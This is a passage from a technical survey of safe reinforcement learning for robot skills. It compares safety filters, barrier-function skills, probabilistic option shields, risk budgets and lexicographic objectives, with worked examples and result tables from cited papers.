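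The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty w‖a − ã‖² for each correction. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.04 when the filter cuts a request for 0.3 m/s to 0.1 m/s, and less for smaller requests. For the policy version, an existing remedy adds the same distance to the training loss at each step. This moves requests only as far as the edge of the safe set, so the gripper would settle at 0.1 m/s. Markgraf and colleagues proposed a second value function that predicts future penalties and can also move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

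They tested all these versions on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers), steering past obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows average returns for TD3, an algorithm whose policy always chooses the same action in a given state. Values closer to zero are better. Each remedy's result uses the best of four penalty weights.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty predictor |
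|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse than putting it in the environment on three of the four tasks, and some of those training runs never converged. With a remedy, it did about as well as the environment version or better. But the standard deviations range from about 5 to 23, and picking the best weight favours the versions that have a weight to tune. Differentiating through the filter also made training about 4 to 12 times slower. For a designer with many skills to train, the environment version is the sensible place to start.

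The penalty weight is as hard to choose here as it was for side effects. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 cut the number of corrections per episode from 194 to 46. On the obstacle task, the same weight raised the number from 84 to 97 and lowered the return from −34 to −48. The best route in that task runs right past the obstacles, so the reward and the penalty conflict. A penalty also changes what the agent optimises, so Oh and colleagues' theorem no longer guarantees the best safe return on the original task.

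A policy that needs correcting 194 times in an episode also depends heavily on the filter. If a sensor fails, this policy might crash almost immediately, whereas one that had learned to stay away from the limit would probably be safe for a while.

### Actions that already respect the limits

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) uses a method called ATACOM, which corrects actions without searching for the closest safe one. For each limit, ATACOM adds a variable for the remaining distance, which for the gripper is d. The robot's state and these distances together must stay on a surface defined by the limits. ATACOM converts each proposed action into a movement along that surface, using only matrix calculations. As the distance to a limit approaches zero, the possible movement towards it shrinks to zero.

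The original method also slows movement away from a limit. For example, if it cuts an approach from 0.3 m/s to 0.03 m/s, it cuts a retreat at 0.3 m/s by about as much. An agent near a limit then has trouble leaving, which wastes training time. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with a version that first cancels any drift towards a limit, then calculates whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer to each limit. It applies only the limits that the robot would approach, so the gripper can retreat at full speed.

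They compared the two versions in simulation, with 15 training runs each. The tasks were air hockey with an industrial robot arm, a simpler version with a three-jointed arm, and a quadrotor that followed a moving target around an obstacle. The new version learned faster on all three tasks and generally performed better at the end. In the full air hockey task, it hit the puck faster and scored more often. Both versions had close to zero violations, although the new one sometimes had more early in training, when it allowed more movement.

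Magliano and colleagues claim the same safety guarantee as the original method, but only with a perfect model and correct constraints. In their air hockey task, where the model left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller, the faster movements caused small violations. The method also assumes that it can cancel the drift towards every limit at once. In practice, this usually requires that the robot is never at more limits at the same time than it has independent ways to move.

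The same problem could arise with walking. In the thesis *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Quadruped Robot Locomotion*, Magliano (2025) applied ATACOM to the Unitree A1, the robot that URSA trained. ATACOM needs a model even when the reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't, and Magliano warned that a large gap between the model and the real robot may lead to violations.

### Skills with their own barriers

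HMARL-CBF, Ahmad and colleagues' method for groups of vehicles that share a road, builds barrier conditions into the skills themselves. A high-level policy picks a skill for each vehicle, and a low-level policy carries it out. Each skill specifies the states in which it should end and the safety conditions that apply while it runs.

At each step, the low-level policy finds its action by solving a small optimisation problem:

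minimise aᵀHa + Fᵀa + wᵀe

subject to a barrier condition for each nearby vehicle or road boundary, and a condition that the vehicle makes progress towards the skill's end state. The vector e measures how far the action falls short on progress, and w sets the price of falling short. Progress is therefore negotiable but the barriers are not. The matrix H and vector F describe which actions the skill prefers. For a gripper skill that prefers 0.3 m/s, the objective might be (v − 0.3)², and with the barrier v ≤ 0.1 the solution would again be 0.1 m/s.

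A neural network sets H, F, w and the strength α of each barrier from the current observation and the chosen skill. Training adjusts this network by differentiating through the optimisation problem, so the filter is part of the policy in Markgraf and colleagues' sense. But the network can still learn something when a barrier is active, because changing α changes the action. In the gripper example, any positive α keeps the gripper on the table, so training can make its approach slower or faster without breaking the limit.

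Ahmad and colleagues proved that every skill stays safe if the limits hold at the start and the action satisfies the barrier conditions from then on. The proof does not establish that such an action always exists. If another car cuts in too closely, the barrier condition for that car may require harder braking than the brakes can deliver.

The tests used five kinds of road in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. A vehicle succeeded if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The table compares the full method with the best of four other learning methods and with three weakened versions. The first weakened version picked skills at random, the second randomly ignored the road-boundary barriers half the time, and the third used a standard controller without barriers.

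| Road | Vehicles | HMARL-CBF | Best other method | Random skills | Some barriers ignored | No barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 15 | 99% | 48% | 94% | 91% | 0% |
| Intersection | 30 | 97% | 73% | 86% | 80% | 14% |
| Roundabout | 30 | 99% | 85% | 68% | 60% | 0% |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 99% | 75% | 65% | 55% | 0% |
| Tollgate | 40 | 99% | 11% | 91% | 92% | 0% |

These improvements are large, and heavier collision penalties did not help the other methods as much. On the bottleneck road, multiplying the penalty by five raised one method's success rate from 9% to 58%, but multiplying it by ten raised it to only 18%. HMARL-CBF still has an advantage in this comparison because its controller contains a model of the vehicle. The version without barriers also has a different controller, so its near-total failure may be partly due to bad driving.

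The skills also worked on roads they had not been trained on. Ahmad and colleagues trained them at the intersection, then trained only a new high-level policy for the merging road and the roundabout. The success rate was 96% on both, only three points lower than with skills trained on those roads. Narrowing the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 metres had little effect on most roads but cut success at the intersection from 97% to 90%. Some vehicles got stuck while changing lanes and ran out of time, and others hit the road boundary.

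The success rates count both crashes and stuck vehicles as failures, so it is unclear how often the barriers failed. The controller used only an approximate model of the vehicle, which could explain some of the crashes. Ahmad and colleagues suggest adding margins for model errors, as in the gripper example. The designer also specifies what each skill is for, and the method does nothing to discourage side effects.

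### When the dynamics change

Margins require a known bound on the error, which a designer may not have. A floor can be wet, or a robot can pick up a load of unknown weight. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, estimate such changes while the robot is moving. Their model predicts the next state as

b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

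The functions g are learned beforehand and stay fixed. Estimating the numbers b is fast enough for the robot to keep updating them from its latest movements during use. The policy also receives b as input, so it can adapt without retraining.

The safety component then samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and blocks those that come too close to a hazard. It sets the safety margin from its recent prediction errors. In the basic version, with 99 past errors and a tolerated failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The next error then has at least a 95% chance of staying within the margin, provided it comes from the same conditions as the past ones. An adaptive version adjusts the margin when conditions change.

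In Safety Gymnasium tests, this reduced violations compared with earlier methods, including under conditions outside the training range. But Kwon and colleagues prove only a bound on the average rate of unsafe steps, and that bound depends on how well the model predicts. A robot that steps onto ice has no data about the ice until it has moved on it, so without a bound worked out in advance, its first step there may break a limit.

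## Shields that judge a whole skill before it runs

A series of steps can lead to an accident even when each step is allowed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who accelerates towards a green light. Accelerating breaks no rule, but if the light then turns red, the car may be too close and too fast to stop in time.

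A safety filter could prevent this if the designer had worked out the safe region, which here depends on when the lights change. Ascari and colleagues instead use a shield, a component that blocks unsafe choices or makes them less likely. Their shield estimates from experience how likely a whole skill is to finish without breaking a rule, and lowers the probability that the agent chooses risky skills.

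### Looking further than one step

Probabilistic Option Shielding extends the probabilistic logic shield that Yang, Marra and colleagues introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023). An earlier shield, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), enforced logical rules about whole sequences of events, but it needed at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. The 2023 shield needs only rules about immediate danger and an estimate of how likely each fact in those rules is. For example, if an obstacle is in front of a car with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, then accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

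A shield that considers only the next moment can be worse than no shield. In a car-racing game, an agent with a shield that simply rejected unsafe actions committed 18% more violations than an agent without one. The shield's sensors were perfect, but they didn't capture the car's inertia. The probabilistic version, combined with an extra penalty during training, halved the violations.

A designer can also write rules that cover several steps. Yang and colleagues tried this in a game where the agent collects stars and avoids moving ghosts. The violations in the table are normalised.

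| Steps ahead | Sensors needed | Size of compiled rules | Evaluation time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not reported |

Looking three steps ahead cut violations by about 30%, but looking four steps ahead was already too slow for a robot to use while moving, and a skill may last dozens of steps.

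### The safety of a whole skill

Ascari and colleagues define the safety of skill z from state s as the expected product of its per-step safety probabilities:

P(safe | s, z) = E[ P(safe | s₀, a₀) · P(safe | s₁, a₁) · … · P(safe | s_T−1, a_T−1) ]

where s₀ = s and T is the number of steps the skill lasts. If a skill has three steps that are 100%, 95% and 90% safe, the product is 0.855. The expectation averages over all the ways the skill might unfold.

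The product is the true probability of a safe run only if the steps' risks are independent given the states and actions, which they may not be. If a robot takes five steps to cross a dark patch of floor that has a 10% chance of being ice, the product is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The true probability is 90%, because the patch is either ice at every step or at none. In this case the error makes the shield too cautious.

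To avoid listing every possible run, the method uses a recursive equation:

P(safe | s, z) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, z) ) ]

Here β(s′) is the probability that the skill ends on reaching the next state s′. For example, if the current step is safe with probability 0.98, the skill then ends with probability 0.25, and the rest of it would be safe with probability 0.8, then the whole skill is safe with probability 0.98 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8), or about 0.83.

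Because the unknown appears on both sides, the equation could have several solutions. For a skill that never ends and is safe at every step, the equation requires only that each state's value equal the average value of the states that follow it, so a value of 0 everywhere satisfies it as well as a value of 1. Ascari and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every skill ends within a fixed number of steps, N. They start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, the guess affects the result only through runs that last more than k steps. No run lasts more than N steps, so after N rounds every guess gives the same answer.

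Computing the expectation exactly would require a model of the environment, so a safety critic learns it from observed steps:

target = P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P̂(s′, z) )

P̂(s, z) ← P̂(s, z) + α · ( target − P̂(s, z) )

P̂ is the current estimate and α is a step size. If P̂(s, z) is 0.5, the step was safe, the skill continues, and the estimate for the next state is 0.9, then with α = 0.1 the new estimate is 0.54. The logic rules determine the safety of the single step, and the critic learns the safety of later steps from experience. The value being estimated doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among skills, so the critic can learn from data collected with any method of choosing, even before the task is known.

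However, the estimate stops when the skill ends. In the braking example from the start, a skill that ends 8 metres from a wall at 10 m/s has broken no rule, so it can be rated 100% safe even though no later skill can prevent the crash. The critic that Kim and colleagues trained on random sequences of skills included such consequences because its estimate continued into the next skill.

### Making risky skills less likely

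When the agent has to choose a skill, the shield multiplies each skill's probability by its estimated safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

Π⁺(z | s) = P(safe | s, z) · Π(z | s) / Σ_z′ P(safe | s, z′) · Π(z′ | s)

Π is the original policy for choosing skills and Π⁺ is the shielded one. If the safety estimates are correct, reweighting never lowers the average safety of the next choice. If q is the safety of a skill drawn from Π, the average safety is E[q] before reweighting and E[q²]/E[q] after it. The second is at least as large because E[q²] is never smaller than E[q]².

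The improvement may still be much smaller than a designer wants. Suppose the policy gives probability 0.9 to a skill that is safe 10% of the time and 0.1 to one that is always safe. Multiplying each probability by the skill's chance of being safe gives weights of 0.09 and 0.1, so the agent still picks the risky skill 47% of the time. The chance of a violation falls only from 81% to 43%, even though a fully safe skill was available.

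Training can also undermine the shield. If the risky skill earns more reward, the policy learns to propose it more often, and when the policy proposes it with probability 0.99, the shielded agent picks it 91% of the time. Yang and colleagues recognised this problem in their one-step shield and added a penalty of −log P(safe) to the training objective. With noisy sensors, reweighting combined with the penalty led to 15.5% fewer violations than reweighting alone. Ascari and colleagues do not describe such a penalty for skills.

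The shield blocks a skill outright only if the skill's safety estimate is exactly zero. The neural critic can't produce a zero, because its output is a sigmoid (a function whose value is strictly between 0 and 1) raised to a fixed power. A low estimate can make a skill extremely unlikely to be chosen, but only if an alternative is rated safer. If every available skill is rated 10% safe, reweighting leaves their probabilities unchanged.

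*Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the leniency can be useful because an agent can learn from the unsafe actions it occasionally takes. A cut-off on risk would suit a robot near people better. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally allows an action only if some way of continuing keeps the risk over the next h steps within a set threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the same rule applied to skills would block the skill that is 10% safe. But this shield can also let the agent reach a state where no action is safe enough, and there it allows the actions whose risk is closest to that of the safest one.

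### How small risks add up

If a shield made every skill 99% safe, and the skills' risks were independent, the chance of running 50 skills safely would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For the whole task to be 99% safe, each skill would have to be about 99.98% safe. *STAP* (2022), a method for planning sequences of robot skills, scores a sequence with a similar product over its skills.

The 60% figure assumes that failures are independent. If all the failures had a single cause, such as a sensor that is broken on one trip in a hundred, the whole task would be 99% safe. If no two failures happened on the same trip, it would be 50% safe.

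Reweighting can't control this total because it ignores the risks the agent has already taken. A shield can instead track how much risk the agent has left. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), the agent starts with an allowance, the highest acceptable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Whenever it acts, it assigns a new allowance to each possible next state. The average of these, weighted by each state's probability, may not exceed the current allowance, and no state may get less than the lowest risk achievable from there. With 4% left and two equally likely next states, the agent could assign 4% to each, or 8% to one and nothing to the other, provided the second state has a risk-free way to continue. The paper proves that the total risk stays within the initial allowance both during and after training,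 but the designer has to know the environment's safety-related dynamics.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps a similar budget without a model. It uses a learned estimate of the lowest achievable cost and limits expected cost instead of the probability of failure. Its bound loosens as the estimate becomes less accurate.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield that keeps a budget must also sometimes interfere with a policy that was already safe. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot down one of two roads, each with a safe lane and a lane that always ends in a crash, and the designer accepts a total crash probability of 0.5. A robot that would take the bad lane on only one of the roads meets the limit, but one that would take it on both always crashes. When the robot heads for the bad lane on the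 left road, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right, so it may block an acceptable policy if it intervenes or allow an unacceptable one if it doesn't.

In practice the loss can be modest. Heck and colleagues tested several shields on a simulated drone delivery in which an unshielded agent crashed with probability 0.24 and the limit was 0.2. A shield that checked each step separately allowed every action, leaving the risk at 0.24. A shield that blocked all avoidable risk allowed only 21% of the agent's actions. Their own shield, which uses the whole history and updates between episodes, allowed 54% and kept the risk at 0.16. It requires a full model of the environment and, like the other budget methods here, works on single actions. Skill-level estimates could in principle be used in such a budget, so that an agent running 50 skills could spread its allowed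 risk over the whole task.

### Tests in a simulated city

Ascari and colleagues tested their shield in the grid city of *LogiCity* (2024), a simulator whose traffic follows logical rules. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. In half the episodes it was school time, and pedestrians stood on the shortest route. The large map, 43 cells by 43, also had a military zone that was always off limits, so the safe route involved a long detour. The stochastic map was 23 by 23 and simulated inertia by giving the agent a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it had chosen.

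Looking ahead should matter most when the agent has inertia. An agent that has just moved up to a pedestrian and then tries to stop has a 30% chance of moving into the pedestrian's cell, yet under the logic rules, stopping always counts as safe. If the agent tries to stop one cell earlier, it enters the pedestrian's cell only if stopping fails twice in a row, which has a probability of 9%.

The agent had four hand-written skills, one for each compass direction, that took it to the next intersection. The researchers trained the shielded agent with PPO for 500,000 steps on each of ten random seeds. They compared it with five other PPO agents. Two chose single moves, one with the one-step logic shield and one without a shield. The other three chose among the four skills. One had no safety mechanism, one had a fixed penalty for violations, and one had a Lagrangian penalty whose weight adjusted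 during training.

The table shows how much the skill-level shield reduced total violations during training. "Online" means the critic learned alongside the policy, and "pretrained" means it learned beforehand.

| Compared with | Large map, online | Stochastic map, online | Stochastic map, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills, no safety mechanism | 87% | not reported | not reported |
| Skills, Lagrangian penalty | 83% | 80% | 99% |
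| Skills, fixed penalty | never learned the task | 79% | 99% |
| Single moves, one-step shield | never learned the task | 75% | 98% |

On the large map, the pretrained version had almost no violations. The agent with the one-step shield also had few, but it never learned to reach the goal. It chose single moves and had to discover a long detour before receiving any reward, so it probably failed more because it lacked skills than because of its shield. The stochastic map gives a better comparison because both agents learned the task there, but they still differed in their skills as well as their shields, and no experiment used a one-step shield within the skills.

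The remaining violations are too many for a hard limit. In the tuning runs, the chosen Lagrangian settings led to 773 violations on the large map and 77 on the stochastic one. Reductions of 83% and 80% would leave about 130 and 15 violations, respectively. The pretrained figures look much better, but they presumably omit violations from the earlier phase when the critic learned.

The conditions were also favourable. Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, although coping with noisy sensors was a main purpose of the original logic shield. A violation ended the episode before the agent could earn its reward, so the reward itself discouraged risky skills. The critic received only the agent's position and whether it was school time. With inertia, the next move also depends on the previous one, so the critic's estimate at an intersection averages over the directions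 from which the agent might have arrived.

The skills were written by hand, so they never changed. An estimate of a skill's safety becomes outdated whenever the skill's policy changes, which happens constantly while an agent is learning its skills. Ascari and colleagues leave learned skills for future work. The shield is therefore most naturally used after skill learning, when the skills are fixed and the agent is learning a downstream task. It adds little computation at that stage. On a laptop, 100,000 steps on the large map took 156 seconds with the online critic and 182 seconds with the one-step shield.

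### Imagining the way to a subgoal

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, also make safety part of the high-level choice, but their agent chooses a place to go instead of a ready-made skill. In their method, ITES, a high-level policy sets a nearby subgoal every 20 steps in the harder tasks, and a low-level policy controls the robot's joints to reach it. Apart from a term that keeps subgoals within reach, the high-level policy maximises

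expected task reward + β · P(subgoal is safe) − λ · expected future cost

A learned cost model supplies the probability, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The last term is there because a safe subgoal can still lie behind an obstacle.

The low-level policy could also break a limit on the way to a safe subgoal, for instance by going too fast. To discourage this, training uses a world model, a set of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. Starting from a real state, the method simulates the policy's next n steps, where n is a random number below 20, and rewards the policy if the cost model rates the final state as safe. Because n varies, checking only the final state still covers the whole path on average. Adding up the danger over every simulated step made training less stable, partly because the world model's errors accumulate.

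Gorbov and colleagues describe this as checking actions in imagination before the robot takes them. In their algorithm, though, the imagined steps only help train the low-level policy. They don't affect which subgoal the agent sets at that moment, and nothing stops a dangerous action when the robot runs.

The tests used a simulated four-legged robot in two mazes and a robot arm that pushed an object. Cost is the number of steps on which the robot was too close to a wall or the object was in a hazardous area. The table compares ITES with SafeDreamer, which also uses a world model, and with whichever other single-level method succeeded most often. The results are averages over five training runs.

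| Task | Cost limit | ITES: success, cost | SafeDreamer: success, cost | Best other method: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88%, 15.2 | 0%, 13 | 38%, 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35%, 183 | 0%, 216.3 | 5%, 154 |
| Pushing | 25 | 42%, 12.8 | 0%, 6.7 | 5%, 54.7 |

Much of the gain in success seems to come from using subgoals. In the C-shaped maze, a version with subgoals and only a Lagrangian penalty reached the goal about as often as ITES. The cost model and world model in ITES reduced cost violations by 42% compared with that version.

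ITES limits only average cost. In the W-shaped maze, the limit of 200 lets the robot spend 40% of a 500-step episode too close to a wall. The cost in the C-shaped maze was 15.2 ± 17.3. If that spread is a standard deviation across the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five values between 0 and 25 with that average can't vary that much.

For a designer, the methods differ mainly in what they need. The shield of Ascari and colleagues needs logical rules and finished skills, and it acts each time the agent chooses a skill. ITES learns from experience which states are unsafe and trains its low-level behaviour at the same time. However, the designer still has to define how a robot's state corresponds to a subgoal, and the trained agent has no safety check.

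*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) checks imagined outcomes while the robot is running. The method predicts the robot's motion from camera images, adds margins based on past prediction errors, and screens both the candidate plans and the final one against physical limits, with a backup manoeuvre available. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, a plan keeps to the limits with a chosen probability. The proof covers only the moments between blocks of actions, so the robot could still break a limit partway through a block.

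## The cases compared and combined

Focused skills avoid changing other variables, and safety filters keep a robot within its limits, but no method covered so far does both. In the table, "enforced" means some part of the controller rules out unsafe actions. "Encouraged" means the agent can still take them, but is penalised for doing so or is less likely to.

| Work | What earns reward | Safety mechanism | Enforced or encouraged | Side effects measured | Where tested |
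|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues; Turner and colleagues | One task | Penalty for changing the environment | Encouraged | Yes | Small grids, SafeLife |
| Colaço Carr and colleagues | Control of target variables | Penalty for changing other variables | Encouraged | Indirectly, through sample paths and task success | Three gridworlds |
| Kim and colleagues | Moving a box far, in varied ways | Safety critic with a self-adjusting weight | Encouraged | No | Simulated two-armed robot |
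| Grillotti and colleagues | Walking forward in requested ways | Self-adjusting weight for each state and skill | Encouraged | No | Four-legged robot, real and simulated |
| Cathomen and colleagues | Varied values of separate variables | Style reward and fixed penalties | Encouraged | No | Four-legged robot, real and simulated |
| Hussonnois and colleagues | Distance and human approval | Reward learned from preferences | Encouraged | No | Rooms with hazards, Safety Gymnasium |
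| Zhang and Guo | One task | Choice of skills with low predicted risk | Encouraged | No | Four simulated robots |
| Oh and colleagues | One task | Filter that replaces unsafe actions | Enforced, if the filter is correct | No | Simulated car |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Driving tasks | Barrier conditions inside each skill | Enforced, if the model is accurate and a safe action exists | No | Simulated traffic |
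| Ascari and colleagues | One task | Lower probability for risky skills | Encouraged | No | Grid city |

All the methods that enforce limits had a person specify what the agent should achieve, and none were tested for side effects. The methods that learn skills that avoid side effects don't enforce limits. The rows can't be ranked by their safety scores because the scores measure different things. For example, Kim and colleagues report the share of episodes without a violation, while Hussonnois and colleagues report a total hazard cost per trip.

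### The combined problem

A designer could take the objective from focused skill discovery and the limits from a safety filter. For each skill z, the problem is then

maximise E[ Σ_{i∈V} rᵢ(z, hⁱ) − ℓ(h) ]

subject to sₜ ∈ K at every step t, with probability 1

The sum rewards control of the target variables V, ℓ penalises changes to the other variables, and K is the safe region. The constraint also has a one-step form. In state s, the agent may choose only from

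A(s) = { actions after which the next state is certain to lie in K }

By definition, every state in the safe region K has at least one such action, so a skill that starts in K always has a permitted action. The constraint is not weighted against the skill reward, so no amount of that reward can offset a violation.

Training could follow the focused VIC loop, with an added filter that replaces any proposed action outside A(s). The discriminators and the penalty would use the states the robot actually reached. Every skill would end in K, and the next could start there as long as the filter kept running.

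Oh and colleagues' theorem covers the safety half of this, but their optimality result would apply only while the discriminators stay fixed, and only if the policy's inputs include the skill's label and starting state. The result also requires bounded rewards, and VIC's log d has no lower bound because d can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the designer would have to clip it at a minimum value.

No work published up to December 2026 appears to test this combination. Kim and colleagues came close by computing the skill reward on the box alone and training with a safety critic, but they had no side-effect penalty and did not enforce the limits. Lin and Brown learned skills from people's preferences. Across six simulated environments, these skills cut safety costs by an average of about 97% compared with training on the task reward alone, but the method did not enforce a hard limit. *COLLIE*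 (2026) uses a small number of human labels to guide skill discovery, partly to avoid hazardous exploration.

### An invented example with four choices

In an invented example, a robot is learning a skill for fetching a tool. There are 16 equally likely labels, so a skill that the discriminator always recognises earns a reward of log 16, or 2.77. Path A passes close to a person and has a 5% risk of breaking a hard limit. Path B keeps clear of the person but leaves a door open, a side effect with a penalty of 1. Path C avoids both problems, but it ends somewhere the discriminator recognises less reliably, so it earns only 2.0. The robot can also do nothing and earn 0.

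| Choice | Skill reward | Risk of a violation | Side-effect cost | Score with a violation penalty of 10 | Score with a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.77 | 5% | 0 | 2.27 | not allowed |
| B | 2.77 | 0 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| C | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, the robot picks A and breaks the limit about one time in twenty. With the hard limit, it picks C.

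The designer could raise the penalty instead. C beats A once the weight exceeds 0.77/0.05, or 15.4. If A's risk were 0.5%, the weight would have to exceed 154. Rarer violations need heavier penalties, and the designer must know both the risk and the difference in reward to set them. A heavy penalty also magnifies mistakes in the estimated risk. If A's risk is 0.5%, the weight is just above 154 and a safety critic wrongly estimates C's risk at 2%, C's penalty is about 3.1. C's score drops to about −1.1, and the robot goes back to A, which still scores almost 2.0.

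The best policy changes again under an expected-cost constraint. If the budget is one violation per hundred runs on average, the best policy takes A one time in five and C otherwise. This uses the whole budget and raises the average score from 2.0 to 2.15.

If C is unavailable, the hard limit still excludes A, so the robot chooses B and leaves the door open. If the designer had also forbidden side effects, the robot's only option would be to do nothing.

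### Ranking objectives instead of weighting them

A lexicographic objective compares options on the most important quantity first and uses the next one only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, worked out when preferences about safety require such a ranking. Their "Safety First" axiom concerns an unacceptable outcome o†:

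ε·o† + (1 − ε)·p ≺ q, for every ε > 0 and all safe p and q

Here p and q are gambles over safe outcomes, and ≺ means "is worse than". Any chance of the unacceptable outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe one.

A single reward can't represent this preference. In the example, a violation penalty of w makes A better than C whenever A's risk is below 0.77/w, and however large w is, a small enough positive risk meets this condition. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore use two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. In their own illustration, an agent gives up a higher reward for a safer route, but takes the higher reward when both routes are equally risky.

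Inside the safe region, this ranking gives the same choices as a hard limit, because the best achievable probability of staying safe is 1. Outside it, the hard limit rules out every option, while the ranking still selects the least risky one, however small the difference in risk. If the only choices were A and a path with a 4.9% risk and a reward of 0.1, the robot would give up nearly all its reward to reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

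*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms for learning with ranked objectives. In each state, one algorithm keeps the actions whose value on the first objective is within a tolerance τ of the best. Among those, it keeps the actions within τ of the best on the second objective, and so on. The paper proves that this algorithm converges to the right policy in a finite environment if, among other conditions, τ is smaller than the gap between any two action values, which a designer usually can't know in advance.

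For larger tolerances, the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 1 when τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. If each violation carries a penalty of 1, this bound permits a whole violation, so even a small tolerance is risky when the first objective is safety. The convergence proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms do not guarantee safety during learning. For a physical robot, it would make more sense to use a filter to enforce the limits and rank only the remaining objectives.

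The designer then has to decide whether avoiding side effects ranks above or below the task. If avoiding side effects ranks above the task, the robot picks C when it can and otherwise does nothing, just as if side effects were forbidden. If the task ranks first, the designer allows some slack in the skill reward. The robot finds the highest skill reward among the safe paths, keeps every safe path whose reward is within the slack of that maximum, and picks the one with the fewest side effects.

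| Slack | Choice with C available | Choice without C |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.77 | B | B |
| 0.77 to just under 2.77 | C | B |
| 2.77 or more | C or nothing (a tie) | Nothing |

Slack is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, because it is the amount of performance the designer will give up to avoid side effects. But it doesn't account for how bad the side effect is. With a slack of 0.5, the robot would take B even if the side effect had a severity of 100, whereas with a weighted penalty it would take C. Slack therefore suits minor side effects, and hard limits should rule out serious damage. Shakerinava and colleagues credit Wray and colleagues (2015) with an algorithm that converges when each objective has some slack, but nobody seems to have applied this ordering to skill discovery.

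### When no choice is safe

If somebody pushes a robot out of the safe region, or the floor is slipperier than the designer assumed, A(s) is empty and the combined problem does not specify an action.

When no action is acceptable, one fallback is to pick the least harmful. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, scores each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable its immediate and later consequences are for other people. A veto allows only actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, those with the highest score. The agent then chooses among the allowed actions according to its own reward. In a small simulated world, people ask for water, which may be poisoned. With two steps left before the deadline, working on another task does no immediate harm but leaves too little time to help, so the veto allows only replacing the water.

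Balogh showed that this veto holds however large the agent's own rewards become, while a fixed penalty can be enough if those rewards are bounded. VIC's reward with 16 labels never exceeds 2.77, but LSD's grows with distance. Even with VIC, a fixed penalty fails if the violation is unlikely enough, as the invented example shows. Balogh's guarantees apply to small, fully specified worlds, and no one has tried the veto on learned robot skills.

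Training needs its own answer, because an agent that starts in a hopeless state will break the limit whatever it does. With a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty can then increase indefinitely. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, penalise only the part of a violation that the agent caused, compared with a default safe policy. Leaving out discounting, their measure of counterfactual harm is

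E[ max( 0, G − max(0, G₀) ) ]

where G is the worst future violation under the learned policy and G₀ is the expected worst violation under the default policy in the same or similar circumstances. The constraint requires this harm to be zero.

For the car travelling at 10 m/s, 8 metres from a wall, the violation can be measured by the speed at impact. Even with full braking at 5 m/s², the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. A skill that brakes this hard therefore causes no counterfactual harm, while one that brakes at 4 m/s² hits the wall at 6 m/s and causes harm of about 1.5 m/s.

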